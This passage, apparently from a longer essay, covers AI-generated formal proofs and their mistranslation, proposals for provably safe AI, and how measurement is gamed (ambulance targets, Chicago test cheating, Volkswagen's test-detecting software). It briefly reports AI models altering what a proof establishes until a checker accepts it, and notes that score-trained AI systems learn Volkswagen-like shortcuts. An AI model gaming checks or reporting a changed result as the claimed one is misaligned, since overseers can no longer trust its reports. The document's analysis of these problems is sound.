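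The largest examples come from mathematics. *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, published by Mint, reports that an OpenAI model spent 88 hours solving a case of the Navier–Stokes problem and 17 hours translating the solution into Lean and checking it. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, according to Bastounis and colleagues. These examples don't show how much work it would now take to verify a new kernel like seL4. But if proofs keep getting easier to produce, more of the remaining work will be writing the specification and making sure it is the right one.

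### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity such as its speed grows without limit in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a smooth flow can blow up. It published a paper containing a written proof, and Lean code that it said formalised the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code and found several differences.

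One difference concerns a function F on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined. The proof uses a second function whose rate of change in a certain direction is F. To show that this second function is smooth enough, the written proof bounds its first *m* derivatives using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of F, whereas the Lean code uses the first *m* + 5.

The reason is easier to see if F is broken up into waves, where |*k*| is the frequency of a wave.

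1. Solving for the new function can make a wave larger by a factor of about |*k*|.
2. Taking *m* derivatives of the solution can make it larger by a further factor of |*k*|<sup>*m*</sup>.
3. If F has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|*k*|<sup>*m*+4</sup>.
4. Together, these leave waves of size at most about 1/|*k*|³.

The number of waves with frequency near *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so their total size behaves like the sum of *r* × 1/*r*³ = 1/*r*², which is finite. With *m* + 3 derivatives, the same calculation would give the sum of 1/*r*, which grows without limit. The Lean code uses a rougher estimate that needs one more derivative, so it reaches the same conclusion under a stronger assumption about F, which makes its result weaker than the paper's. The calculation above suggests that the paper's bound is also right, but Lean did not check that bound.

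The other main example is a bound on an effect of pressure. The paper states the bound in terms of one quantity, but the Lean code adds a second and reaches its bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

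The way AI systems produce these translations makes such differences likely. A model writes a Lean proof guided by the written one and revises it until Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains a mistake, the model can succeed only by departing from the written proof, as ChatGPT did with the wrong factorisation.

### Trusting a theorem and trusting a paper

Someone who only wants to know whether the flow can blow up can skip the written proof if she trusts Lean's core program, confirms that the code adds no unproved assumptions, and checks that the final statement and the definitions it uses describe the Navier–Stokes problem. The statement and definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. But a mathematician who wants to use the *m* + 4 bound in her own work, or learn the method, relies on the paper. The Lean code is little help to her, so someone has to check the written argument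 in the traditional way.

A later result shows how much these two kinds of trust can differ. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean matched the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI had not yet released the written proof.

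De Millo and colleagues would have found it strange that the physicists accepted a theorem no community had absorbed. It now seems possible to have good grounds for believing a theorem without the social process they described. Their account holds up better for understanding a theorem, because mathematicians who have not followed a proof cannot generalise it or use its ideas elsewhere, however certain they are of the result.

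### Why faithful translation is hard

Checking the final statement can be difficult. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, a textbook author picks a polynomial equation containing a whole number *n* and several unknowns. The author defines *N* as the smallest *n* for which the equation has no solution in non-negative whole numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

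The remark is simple, but a translation into Lean can still get it wrong. Suppose the equation is *x* + *y* − *n* = 0. It has a solution for every *n*, because *x* can equal *n* and *y* can equal 0. So there is no smallest *n* without a solution, and neither *N* nor *r* exists. Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets *N* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean correctly confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, even though the *r* in the text does not exist.

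To avoid this mistake in every case, a translator would have to work out whether *N* exists for any equation an author might choose, which is harder than the halting problem. A machine that solved the halting problem could determine whether the equation has a solution for a particular *n*, because a search for solutions finishes only if there is one. But it would still have to try *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, perhaps for ever. Bastounis and colleagues show that, even with such a machine, no method can settle the question for all such equations with nine or more unknowns. They also show that other ambiguities are harder still, with no upper limit on their difficulty.

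The theorem is less discouraging in practice than it sounds. Like Rice's theorem, it rules out only a method that works in every case, and most authors define things that plainly exist. A translator can also write "if *N* exists, then..." and leave the condition for the author to resolve, but it cannot safely supply a default value and report success.

Ordinary mistranslation is probably the bigger problem. In spring 2026 Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, mainly using other AI models to check that the meaning was preserved. One expert looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error, although the code had passed Lean's checks. This was one reader's judgement of one book.

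### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised 14 others to repair proofs and correct claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Eigner and colleagues count 719 manuscripts because of the three withdrawals.

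OpenAI says its own audit found the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts in all, or about 2.4%. This figure is not an estimate of the error rate, because few people had read most of the other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the roughly 58% of results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

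Results without a Lean proof have to be checked by mathematicians who are willing to read them. A senior colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said he would have thrown it straight in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor, according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Some of these results therefore have neither a machine check nor much prospect of a human one. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first. Readers would then at least have known where to begin.

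### The fidelity audit

Eigner and colleagues propose a fidelity audit to find out whether a check addressed the author's claim. The auditor first copies out the claim in the author's words and lists every reading of anything ambiguous. The auditor then fixes this as the target, so that nobody can replace it with something easier to prove. Next, the auditor translates the formal code literally into plain language, compares it with the target, and gives each claim one of five verdicts.

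| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The audit found no difference from the claim | A proof that a maximum rounds to 0.37, if the author meant a rounded figure |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | ChatGPT's corrected factorisation |
| Statement changed | The code establishes something else | The *m* + 5 bound in place of *m* + 4 |
| Undecided | The audit cannot establish whether the code is faithful | A remark about *r* when nobody knows if *N* exists |
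| Not proven | A faithful attempt at a proof failed | An argument that depends on a sign error |

In one part of the audit, the auditor deliberately changes a condition to test whether the check detects it. ChatGPT's Lean proof showed that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. If the auditor removes the condition on *x*, the proof should fail, because the expression equals −9 at *x* = −2. If Lean still accepts it, the code must be proving a different statement.

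The audit is a sensible list of precautions, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. Eigner and colleagues ran their mathematical tools on an example with two claims, far too few to show how many mistranslations an audit would miss. They also allow the auditor to be an AI, and AI checkers did badly on Meta's textbooks. They reserve some decisions for a human, such as which reading of an ambiguous claim to use. That works for questions about what the author meant, but she can't determine whether *N* exists by recalling what she meant.

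### Proofs about AI in the physical world

Some researchers want to use proofs to make powerful AI systems safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that this is the only reliable way to control an AI more capable than people, because no amount of intelligence lets a system do what is mathematically impossible. AI could do the hard work of finding the proofs, and people could check them with small, simple programs. Hardware could be designed to run only code that came with a proof.

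*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes what a guarantee of an AI's safety would need: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the model. The proof may show only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

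Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that we cannot get strong guarantees of this kind about the physical world. He argued that the threats people worry about most involve systems such as human bodies and societies, which are too complicated to model accurately, and that nobody could measure their starting state in enough detail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic made a similar case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Both objections extend Fetzer's point about computers to much less predictable surroundings.

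Supporters can answer that a proof does not always need an accurate model, because a cautious one is sometimes enough. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order never makes anything harmful would require predicting what every possible sequence does in a living body. It is much easier to prove that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list. The machine would then refuse many harmless orders, and people would still have to decide what belongs on the list, but neither problem requires a model of the body.

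David Manheim used self-driving cars to defend proofs that rest on stated assumptions. Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 30 metres per second. The rear car takes a second to react and then slows by at least 6 metres per second every second, while the front car slows by at most 8. The rear car needs up to 105 metres to stop and the front car needs at least 56.25, so a gap of 48.75 metres guarantees that they do not collide. If worn tyres mean that the rear car can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, the proof is still correct, but its assumption about the rear car's braking is false, and that car needs 142.5 metres to stop and may hit the one in front.

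This kind of guarantee is useful if someone can check its assumptions. A garage can test the brakes, and a car can slow down when its sensors detect ice. Dickson's objection is much stronger for an AI that mainly affects people by talking to them. To prove that an assistant never manipulates its users, researchers would need a precise definition of manipulation and a model of how people respond to what they read, and they don't have either.

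## Work whose quality outsiders cannot measure

Much ordinary work has no precise definition of success. Nobody has an exact definition of a well-policed city, or an accurate model of what keeps one safe, yet people still have to decide whether their police are any good. Judging this would be hard even if every officer were honest, because outsiders often cannot see what officers do or tell what difference it makes.

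### Wilson's four types of agency

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by these two problems in his book *Bureaucracy* (1989). An agency's outputs are the work its staff do, such as patrolling a street or teaching a lesson. Its outcomes are the effects of that work on the world, such as less crime or better-educated children.

| Type of agency | Can managers observe outputs? | Can managers observe outcomes? | Examples |
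|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection, the post, state pensions |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Workplace safety inspection, an army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war, forest rangers |
| Coping | No | No | Schools, police patrols, diplomacy |

A pensions manager can count the payments and check that they went to the right people. An army officer in peacetime can watch every drill, but nobody learns whether the drills would win a war, so the army tends to insist that soldiers follow procedure exactly. In wartime a commander can see whether his troops took the hill but cannot watch most of the fighting, so he relies on their training and sense of duty. A head teacher sees few lessons and cannot easily separate what pupils learned at school from what they learned elsewhere. Managers of coping agencies such as schools often hear about their staff's work mainly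 through complaints, which are a poor guide to how staff work on an ordinary day.

Police forces fit the table badly. Patrol officers mostly work out of their managers' sight and have an uncertain effect on crime, but detectives' results are easier to see, because a case either ends in a conviction or doesn't. The size of the area also matters. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, argued that crime rates for a whole city are a poor measure of its police, who are not fully responsible for rises or falls in robberies. But he thought a force could measure its effect on one neighbourhood. For example, it could pay a resident to count drug dealers and aggressive beggars at set times, or survey people by telephone before and after a change in policing. A force may therefore be a coping agency when judged by the whole city but closer to a craft agency at the level of a neighbourhood.

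The police might only push offenders into the next neighbourhood, though Wilson argued that usually much less than all of the crime moves. A bigger problem is that he deliberately left out other things people want from the police, including fair treatment. Officers could clear a park of rough sleepers by harassing them, and the resident's count would show an improvement.

### Seeing the work and understanding it

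The management scholar William Ouchi had already proposed a similar scheme in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979). He asked whether an organisation can measure its results, and whether anyone knows which actions produce them. (He called the results "outputs", but they are closer to Wilson's outcomes.) Each combination of answers leads to a different form of management.

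| | People know which actions produce the result | People do not know |
|---|---|---|
| **They can measure the result** | Supervise the actions or the result (the Apollo moon programme) | Supervise the result (a fashion boutique) |
| **They cannot measure the result well** | Supervise the actions (a tin-can factory) | Select people who share the right values, and reinforce those values (a research laboratory) |

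Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique owner can judge her buyers by how far she had to mark down each one's leftover stock. A supervisor in a tin-can factory can tell that the cans are good without inspecting them, by seeing that everyone follows the right steps. Apollo's managers had hundreds of ground controllers monitor every step. They could have judged the work by whether the capsule came back, but a single failure would have been too damaging.

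A research laboratory cannot tell its scientists which steps to follow, because nobody has a recipe for discoveries, and it cannot readily judge them by results, because the value of a discovery may take fifty years to appear. So it hires people whose long training has taught them to care about good science, and maintains those values through seminars, conferences and journal articles. Ouchi calls this clan control. He contrasts it with control by markets, which rely on prices, and by bureaucracies, which rely on rules and supervision. In *Markets, Bureaucracies and Clans* (1980), he argues that clans work best when members share goals and their performance is hard to judge.

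Clan control costs little to run once it exists, but it works poorly when staff turnover is high, and Ouchi warns that a clan can drift a long way off course before anyone corrects it. Outsiders can also check very little of it. Markets can be inexpensive too. In a company's parts division that Ouchi studied, 22 people could buy about 100,000 different items a year because they relied on competing bids for most of the checking. The warehouse needed about 1,400 people, including some 150 managers. Much of the difference in staffing must come from the physical work of moving goods, so it is weak evidence about the cost of supervision.

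Ouchi's question about knowledge matters because managers may be able to watch work without being able to judge it. A head teacher who cannot see lessons could put a camera in every classroom, which would remove one of the two obstacles in Wilson's scheme. But the recordings would help her judge the teaching only if she knew which kinds of teaching work. Similarly, managers can watch safety inspectors closely without knowing whether their visits prevent accidents.

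### Credence goods

Buyers have similar trouble judging what they pay for. Economists call something a search good if the buyer can judge its quality before paying, as with the colour of a coat. She can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality she cannot judge even after normal use unless she pays for more information. One product may combine all three kinds of quality. A car buyer can see the paint in the showroom and learn within a week whether the seats are comfortable, but she may never find out how well the car would protect her in a crash.

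Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. A good result does not show that the work was necessary. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that new brake shoes work just as well even if the old ones did not need replacing. Nor does a bad result show that the expert was careless, since a wisdom tooth that was healthy at the last examination may later start to hurt.

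The expert who diagnoses a fault often also sells the repair, so he gains by finding more faults. A driver can protect herself by paying a second mechanic for an opinion and making clear that he will not get the repair job, but a second opinion on six years of schooling is much harder to get.

Competition doesn't solve this. Wilson notes that private schools and hospitals could in principle let the market define success, since bad ones would lose customers and close. But patients who can't tell whether they needed an operation may keep returning to a surgeon who performs too many.

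### Private prisons and unwritten quality

When a government pays a company to run a prison, its officials can often see how good the service is by walking round the building. But much of what they see would be hard to prove in court, like the research assistant's lack of effort. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used this difference between observable and verifiable quality to work out when governments should run services themselves.

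A prison contract could require the company to meet the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult prisons. The food standards covered the number of meals, the calories and the time between meals. But many of the other standards required only that a prison have a written policy, without specifying what the policy should be.

Hart and colleagues found the most serious gaps in the rules on force and on the quality of guards. The Association's standard allowed guards to use force only when "justifiable" and as a last resort, which left nearly everything to their judgement. Guards needed 120 hours of training in their first year, but the standards said little about the quality of the training or the guards. One Tennessee contract also required a quarter of the security staff to have at least a year's experience when the prison opened. A company could meet all these terms with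 low-paid, poorly chosen guards.

Their model concerns who decides whatever the contract leaves open. A private contractor can make any cost cut that the contract does not forbid, and keeps the savings while the public bears the loss of quality. A public manager needs the government's permission to make the same cut, so the manager and the government bargain over the savings minus the harm. In the simplest version, the manager gets half of that amount.

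In an invented example, effort costing *e* saves 6√*e* in running costs and reduces the service's value to the public by *e*.

1. Society does best when 6√*e* − *e* − *e* is largest, which happens at *e* = 2.25.
2. The contractor ignores the harm and maximises 6√*e* − *e*, which gives *e* = 9.
3. The public manager receives half of 6√*e* − *e* but bears the whole cost of the effort. The best choice for that manager is *e* = 1.

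| Who decides | Effort | Costs saved | Quality lost | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 2.25 | 9 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Private contractor | 9 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Public manager | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The contractor cuts so much that the harm and effort use up the whole saving. The public manager is too cautious, but society loses little from that caution here. If the cuts did no harm, the contractor would produce a net gain of 9, compared with 6.75 for the public manager. Hart and colleagues think rubbish collection is close to this no-harm case, since poorly chosen staff do little damage there.

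In the model, managers can also work to improve quality. A contractor must persuade the government to pay extra for any improvement, so he gets only half of its value. A public manager gets half at most, and less if the government can easily hire someone else to carry out the idea. Private firms therefore have more reason both to innovate and to cut costs. This favours private firms for weapons, where innovation matters a lot and the buyer can write down how the weapon must perform. Prisons offer less room for innovation and more for harmful cuts, so Hart and colleagues see a plausible case for keeping them public, especially maximum-security ones.

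Corruption or patronage could change the conclusion, because a politician may award a contract for a bribe or keep a service public to give jobs to supporters. Public ownership weakens the manager's motive to reduce quality, but it doesn't make quality easier to measure.

Hart and colleagues say the evidence is thin. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper, mainly because they paid guards less. Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over fifteen months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at the public prisons, and 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6. The state rated all three highly. It gave these figures little weight because the prisons might have recorded incidents differently, so even with injury counts, someone has to check how each prison recorded them.

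A detention centre in New Jersey gives more mixed support. The company ESMOR won the contract partly by assuming low wages, and was able to hire people who had guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. But ESMOR had also broken the contract's terms on training, and the government had failed to enforce them, so part of the failure involved quality that the contract did cover.

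### Why more data may not settle the question

Collecting more information could close some of these gaps, but others would remain even if outsiders could see every record an institution had.

The simplest obstacle to measuring quality is delay. If it takes thirty years to learn what a laboratory's discoveries are worth, the evidence comes too late to guide this year's budget. By then most of the scientists will have left, and the evidence will be about a laboratory that no longer exists in the same form.

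A record of what happened also leaves out what would have happened otherwise. Wilson notes that a hospital's recovery rate may depend more on how patients look after themselves than on its doctors. Researchers can sometimes make a fair comparison when chance decides who gets a service. For example, when a popular school fills its places by lottery, they can compare the children who won places with those who lost. This method needs many similar cases, so it can't be used to evaluate a foreign ministry, because a country has only one and can't assign half of its crises to another.

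It can be impossible to divide credit even when we know exactly what would have happened without each person. Suppose an operation succeeds only if both the surgeon and the anaesthetist do their jobs properly. The whole benefit disappears if either is missing, so each can claim 100% of the credit, and no further measurement will show how to divide it. Ouchi similarly argues that teamwork in hospitals makes it nearly impossible to judge each person's contribution.

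People may also disagree about what an institution is for. Hart and colleagues consider letting judges choose which private prison to send each convict to, so that better prisons would get more business. They point out that some judges might choose worse prisons to make the punishment harsher. Complete information about prison conditions would help those judges find the worst prison, but it would not settle whether they should send convicts there.

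### Judgement against monitoring

Close monitoring may do little good when outsiders cannot measure work well. It may do harm if staff start aiming for a good score instead of the work's purpose. Several large studies have compared organisations that trust their staff's judgement with those that monitor staff closely.

Rasul and Rogger (2013), in *Management of bureaucrats and public service delivery*, studied 4,700 public projects in Nigeria, using independent engineers' assessments of each project's progress. Work had never begun on 38% of them. The researchers also surveyed management in the organisations responsible. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between organisations) in officials' autonomy was associated with an 18% higher completion rate, and the same increase in the use of incentives and monitoring with a 14% lower one. Both associations are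 in the same directions in the version published in 2018.

This result is surprising because engineers can inspect a building site, so monitoring ought to work better there than in a school. But the result does not establish that monitoring caused the failures. Managers may have tightened supervision because projects were already going wrong, or given more freedom to staff who were already good.

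Rasul, Rogger and Williams found the same pattern in progress reports on 3,600 projects in Ghana (*Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*). The Nigerian result is therefore less likely to be an accident, but two of the researchers also worked on that study, and the association may still not be causal. In a later article on the Ghanaian data, *Management, Organizational Performance, and Task Clarity* (2021), the three researchers found that monitoring had a less negative association with completion when the task was clear from the start, as we would expect from Ouchi's scheme.

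A field experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, provides better evidence of cause. Oriana Bandiera and colleagues (2021) studied about 600 government purchasing officers and gave a random subset more freedom from the officials who approved their spending. The officers with more freedom paid about 9% less for goods of the same quality. Performance bonuses had little effect overall, though they helped where the approving officials did not delay purchases. The experiment used standard goods whose prices the researchers could compare, so it is weaker evidence about diplomacy or teaching.

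Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, studied work that is harder to judge. He collected ratings of more than 9,000 foreign aid projects by nine agencies in 140 countries. He scored each agency's autonomy using surveys about how secure its political backing was and how willing it was to give up control. He then compared each agency's projects in stable countries with its projects in fragile ones.

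All the agencies did worse in fragile countries, but those with little autonomy declined the most. The least autonomous agencies' predicted rating was over half a point lower, on a six-point scale, in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia. The drop for the most autonomous agencies was much smaller. Honig's explanation is that field staff know things they cannot prove to head office. For example, an aid worker may sense that the minister backing a training project is about to lose his job, and start involving career officials who will stay. If her managers require evidence for every change of plan, she may not be able to act in time. Honig expects tight control to work well where targets closely match the goal.

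Honig's results do not show which agencies are best, because one agency's "4" may be another's "3". Comparing each agency only with itself removes the effect of any tendency to rate generously everywhere. It would not remove a bias that varies by country, such as tightly controlled agencies being more candid about failure in fragile states. Honig checked some ratings against project documents and found broad agreement. But he studied only nine agencies, and the autonomous ones may also differ in other ways, such as having more experienced staff.

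Monitoring can still help. In rural Rajasthan, Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan had teachers at randomly chosen schools photograph themselves with their pupils at the start and end of each day, using cameras with tamper-proof dates. The teachers' pay depended on how many days they attended. They were absent about 21% of the time, compared with 42% for teachers at the other schools, and their pupils' test scores rose. The cameras could not record whether anyone taught well, but many teachers had not been turning up.

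## How measurement changes the work being measured

Employers who reward only the part of a job that they can count run the risk that workers will put less effort into the rest. The teachers in Rajasthan earned more for turning up, which the cameras recorded in two daily photographs, but they don't seem to have taught with less effort, since their pupils' scores rose.

### A bonus for half the job

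Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed when rewarding measured performance does more harm than good. Suppose a teacher divides her time between basic skills, which a standard test measures, and reasoning, which it does not. She teaches some of both without a bonus, because most people are willing to do some work without extra pay. If the school pays her for test scores, she will probably work harder, but she may also move effort from reasoning to basic skills.

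In condensed form, their formula for the best bonus is

bonus = (*B*<sub>1</sub> − *s* × *B*<sub>2</sub>) / (1 + *r* × *σ*² × *k*).

*B*<sub>1</sub> is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and *B*<sub>2</sub> is the value of the same amount of effort on reasoning. The teacher drops *s* units of effort on reasoning for each unit she adds to basic skills. The denominator makes the bonus smaller if test scores depend heavily on luck (*σ*²), if the teacher dislikes risk (*r*) or if extra effort quickly becomes unpleasant (*k*). But the numerator determines whether to pay a bonus at all. If *B*<sub>1</sub> is less than *s* × *B*<sub>2</sub>, any bonus does harm, because pupils lose more in reasoning than they gain in basic skills.

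In an invented example, an hour of basic skills is worth £10 to the pupils and an hour of reasoning is worth £30. The teacher drops half an hour of reasoning for each hour she adds to basic skills, so the pupils lose £15 (*s* × *B*<sub>2</sub>) for every £10 they gain.

| Bonus per hour of basic skills | Hours on basic skills | Hours on reasoning | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | £800 |
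| £3 | 24 | 18 | £780 |
| £6 | 28 | 16 | £760 |

With the £6 bonus, the teacher works four more hours and does 40% more of the work the test measures. An official who saw only the test scores would think the bonus had succeeded. He would be right if an hour of reasoning were worth only £12, because the bonus would then raise the total value from £440 to £472.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, although delays are common. A builder can save time by doing careless work, which a homeowner may not notice. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

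### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described a related problem in 1975. Central bankers had tried to steer the economy using past relationships between the money supply and other statistics, but those relationships then broke down. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote his conclusion that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. It is stronger than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency.

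The psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim in 1976 that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the work it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

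People often use these laws to describe three different failures. Workers may neglect whatever earns no reward, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, or they may falsify the figures. A measure can also stop tracking the goal when people select whatever scores best, even if every figure is accurate. The distinction matters because an audit of the figures would catch only the falsification.

### Ambulances that had to arrive in eight minutes

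In 1996 the government set ambulance services in England a target of reaching 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Few services met it until 2002, when the target began to count heavily towards each service's annual rating of zero to three stars. Managers of services rated zero stars risked losing their jobs.

The ratings gave less weight to a target for other emergency calls, which was to reach 95% of them within 14 minutes in towns or 19 minutes in rural areas. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) gives the number of services that reached each standard, out of 31 (32 in the first year).

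| Year | Category A calls within 8 minutes | Other calls within 14 or 19 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 3 | 13 |
| 2001–02 | 13 | 18 |
| 2002–03 | 17 | 13 |
| 2003–04 | 22 | 11 |
| 2004–05 | 26 | 7 |

In 2004 the government suspended the target for other calls for six months, and performance on them got worse. This is what we would expect if services concentrated on the calls that mattered most for their ratings. Giving priority to dying patients is reasonable, but staff also alleged that some services had moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls in time. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that patients with no immediate need, for whom there was no target, sometimes waited several hours.

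Bevan and Hood describe a worse case, in which a hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Some ambulance services also falsified their times. A graph of response times should fall fairly smoothly after its peak, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. Inspectors predicted the number of calls between eight and nine minutes from the number between seven and eight, and compared the prediction with the records. They concluded that about a third of services had "corrected" some of their times.

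This falsification does not explain most of the improvement. Bevan and Hamblin report that even the most dramatic corrections would have raised a service's result by at most six percentage points, while results had improved by up to 20. Scotland and Wales had the same target without the ratings, and their services still reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time. A bigger doubt is that services may have been counting different things, since the share of emergency calls they put in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

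### Cheating teachers in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago began holding back pupils who scored below a set mark on a standardized test and putting schools with poor reading scores on probation. Some teachers responded by changing answers on their pupils' papers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for two signs of this cheating.

One sign of cheating was a class whose scores jumped one year and failed to keep pace the next, since pupils who have really learned more usually keep much of what they gained. The other was a strange pattern of answers. Many pupils in a class might get easy questions wrong and then give the same correct answers to a run of hard ones, because a teacher in a hurry had filled in the same block on each paper.

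Both signs can have innocent explanations. Scores may jump temporarily because a class had a good teacher one year and a bad one the next, and answers may look strange because the class spent weeks on one topic. In most classes the two signs were largely unrelated, but temporary jumps were much more common in the classes with the strangest answers. From this excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year. Fairly small changes in incentives had a large effect on how often cheating happened.

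The school authorities later retested about 120 classes under close supervision. Scores in the suspect classes fell by more than a grade level on average, while classes with large gains and ordinary answers mostly kept their gains. The retest makes the finding much more convincing because it did not depend on the statistical method that had identified the suspect classes.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

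A carmaker has to show that a new model's exhaust is clean enough before selling it in the United States. Regulators relied on a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that used the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other readings to detect when the car was being tested. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

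In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly kept within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had used software that detected laboratory tests and fully enabled the emissions controls only during them. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

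Volkswagen deceived its regulators without having to falsify any readings, because its cars did produce clean exhaust in the laboratory. A regulator who approves any model with a low reading selects for everything that lowers readings, including better engines and software that detects the test. AI systems trained to get high scores sometimes learn similar shortcuts.

Choosing winners by a measure can make it less reliable even if nobody tries to game it. Suppose that schools' exam results depend equally on teaching and luck, and that both follow a bell curve. If a school scores 20 points above average, typically only 10 of those points come from its teaching. If it scores 40 above, only 20 do. So the higher the score a government requires for a prize, the more it will overrate the winners' teaching.

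### Adopting the form without the function

Measurement can also leave the work almost unchanged. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help. A hospital might set up a safety committee because inspectors and funders think a proper hospital has one. If the committee's rules would slow down the wards, staff can let it meet and file its minutes while they carry on as before. Such ceremonial compliance is easiest to keep up in what Wilson called coping agencies, where outsiders can see neither the work nor its results. Michael Power later made a related argument about organisations that rearrange their work to suit auditors.

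The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock think the same thing happens to whole governments. They call it isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes that evolved to look like venomous ones. A government that needs loans can pass a model anti-corruption law much faster than it can stop officials taking bribes. The monitoring group Global Integrity once gave Uganda's laws nearly full marks, but scored the country far lower on how those laws worked in practice.

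Another experiment in Rajasthan shows how officials can undermine a measure by granting exemptions. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster helped to introduce tamper-proof time stamps for government nurses, and the local health administration agreed to cut the pay of those who were often absent. Attendance at first rose to about twice the level at other health centres, but after sixteen months the difference had gone because the administration had excused nurses from work on more and more days. The records showed few unexcused absences even though many of the centres were empty. The teachers' camera scheme probably lasted longer partly because a charity ran it and controlled the teachers' pay.

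### Two rewards that seem to have worked

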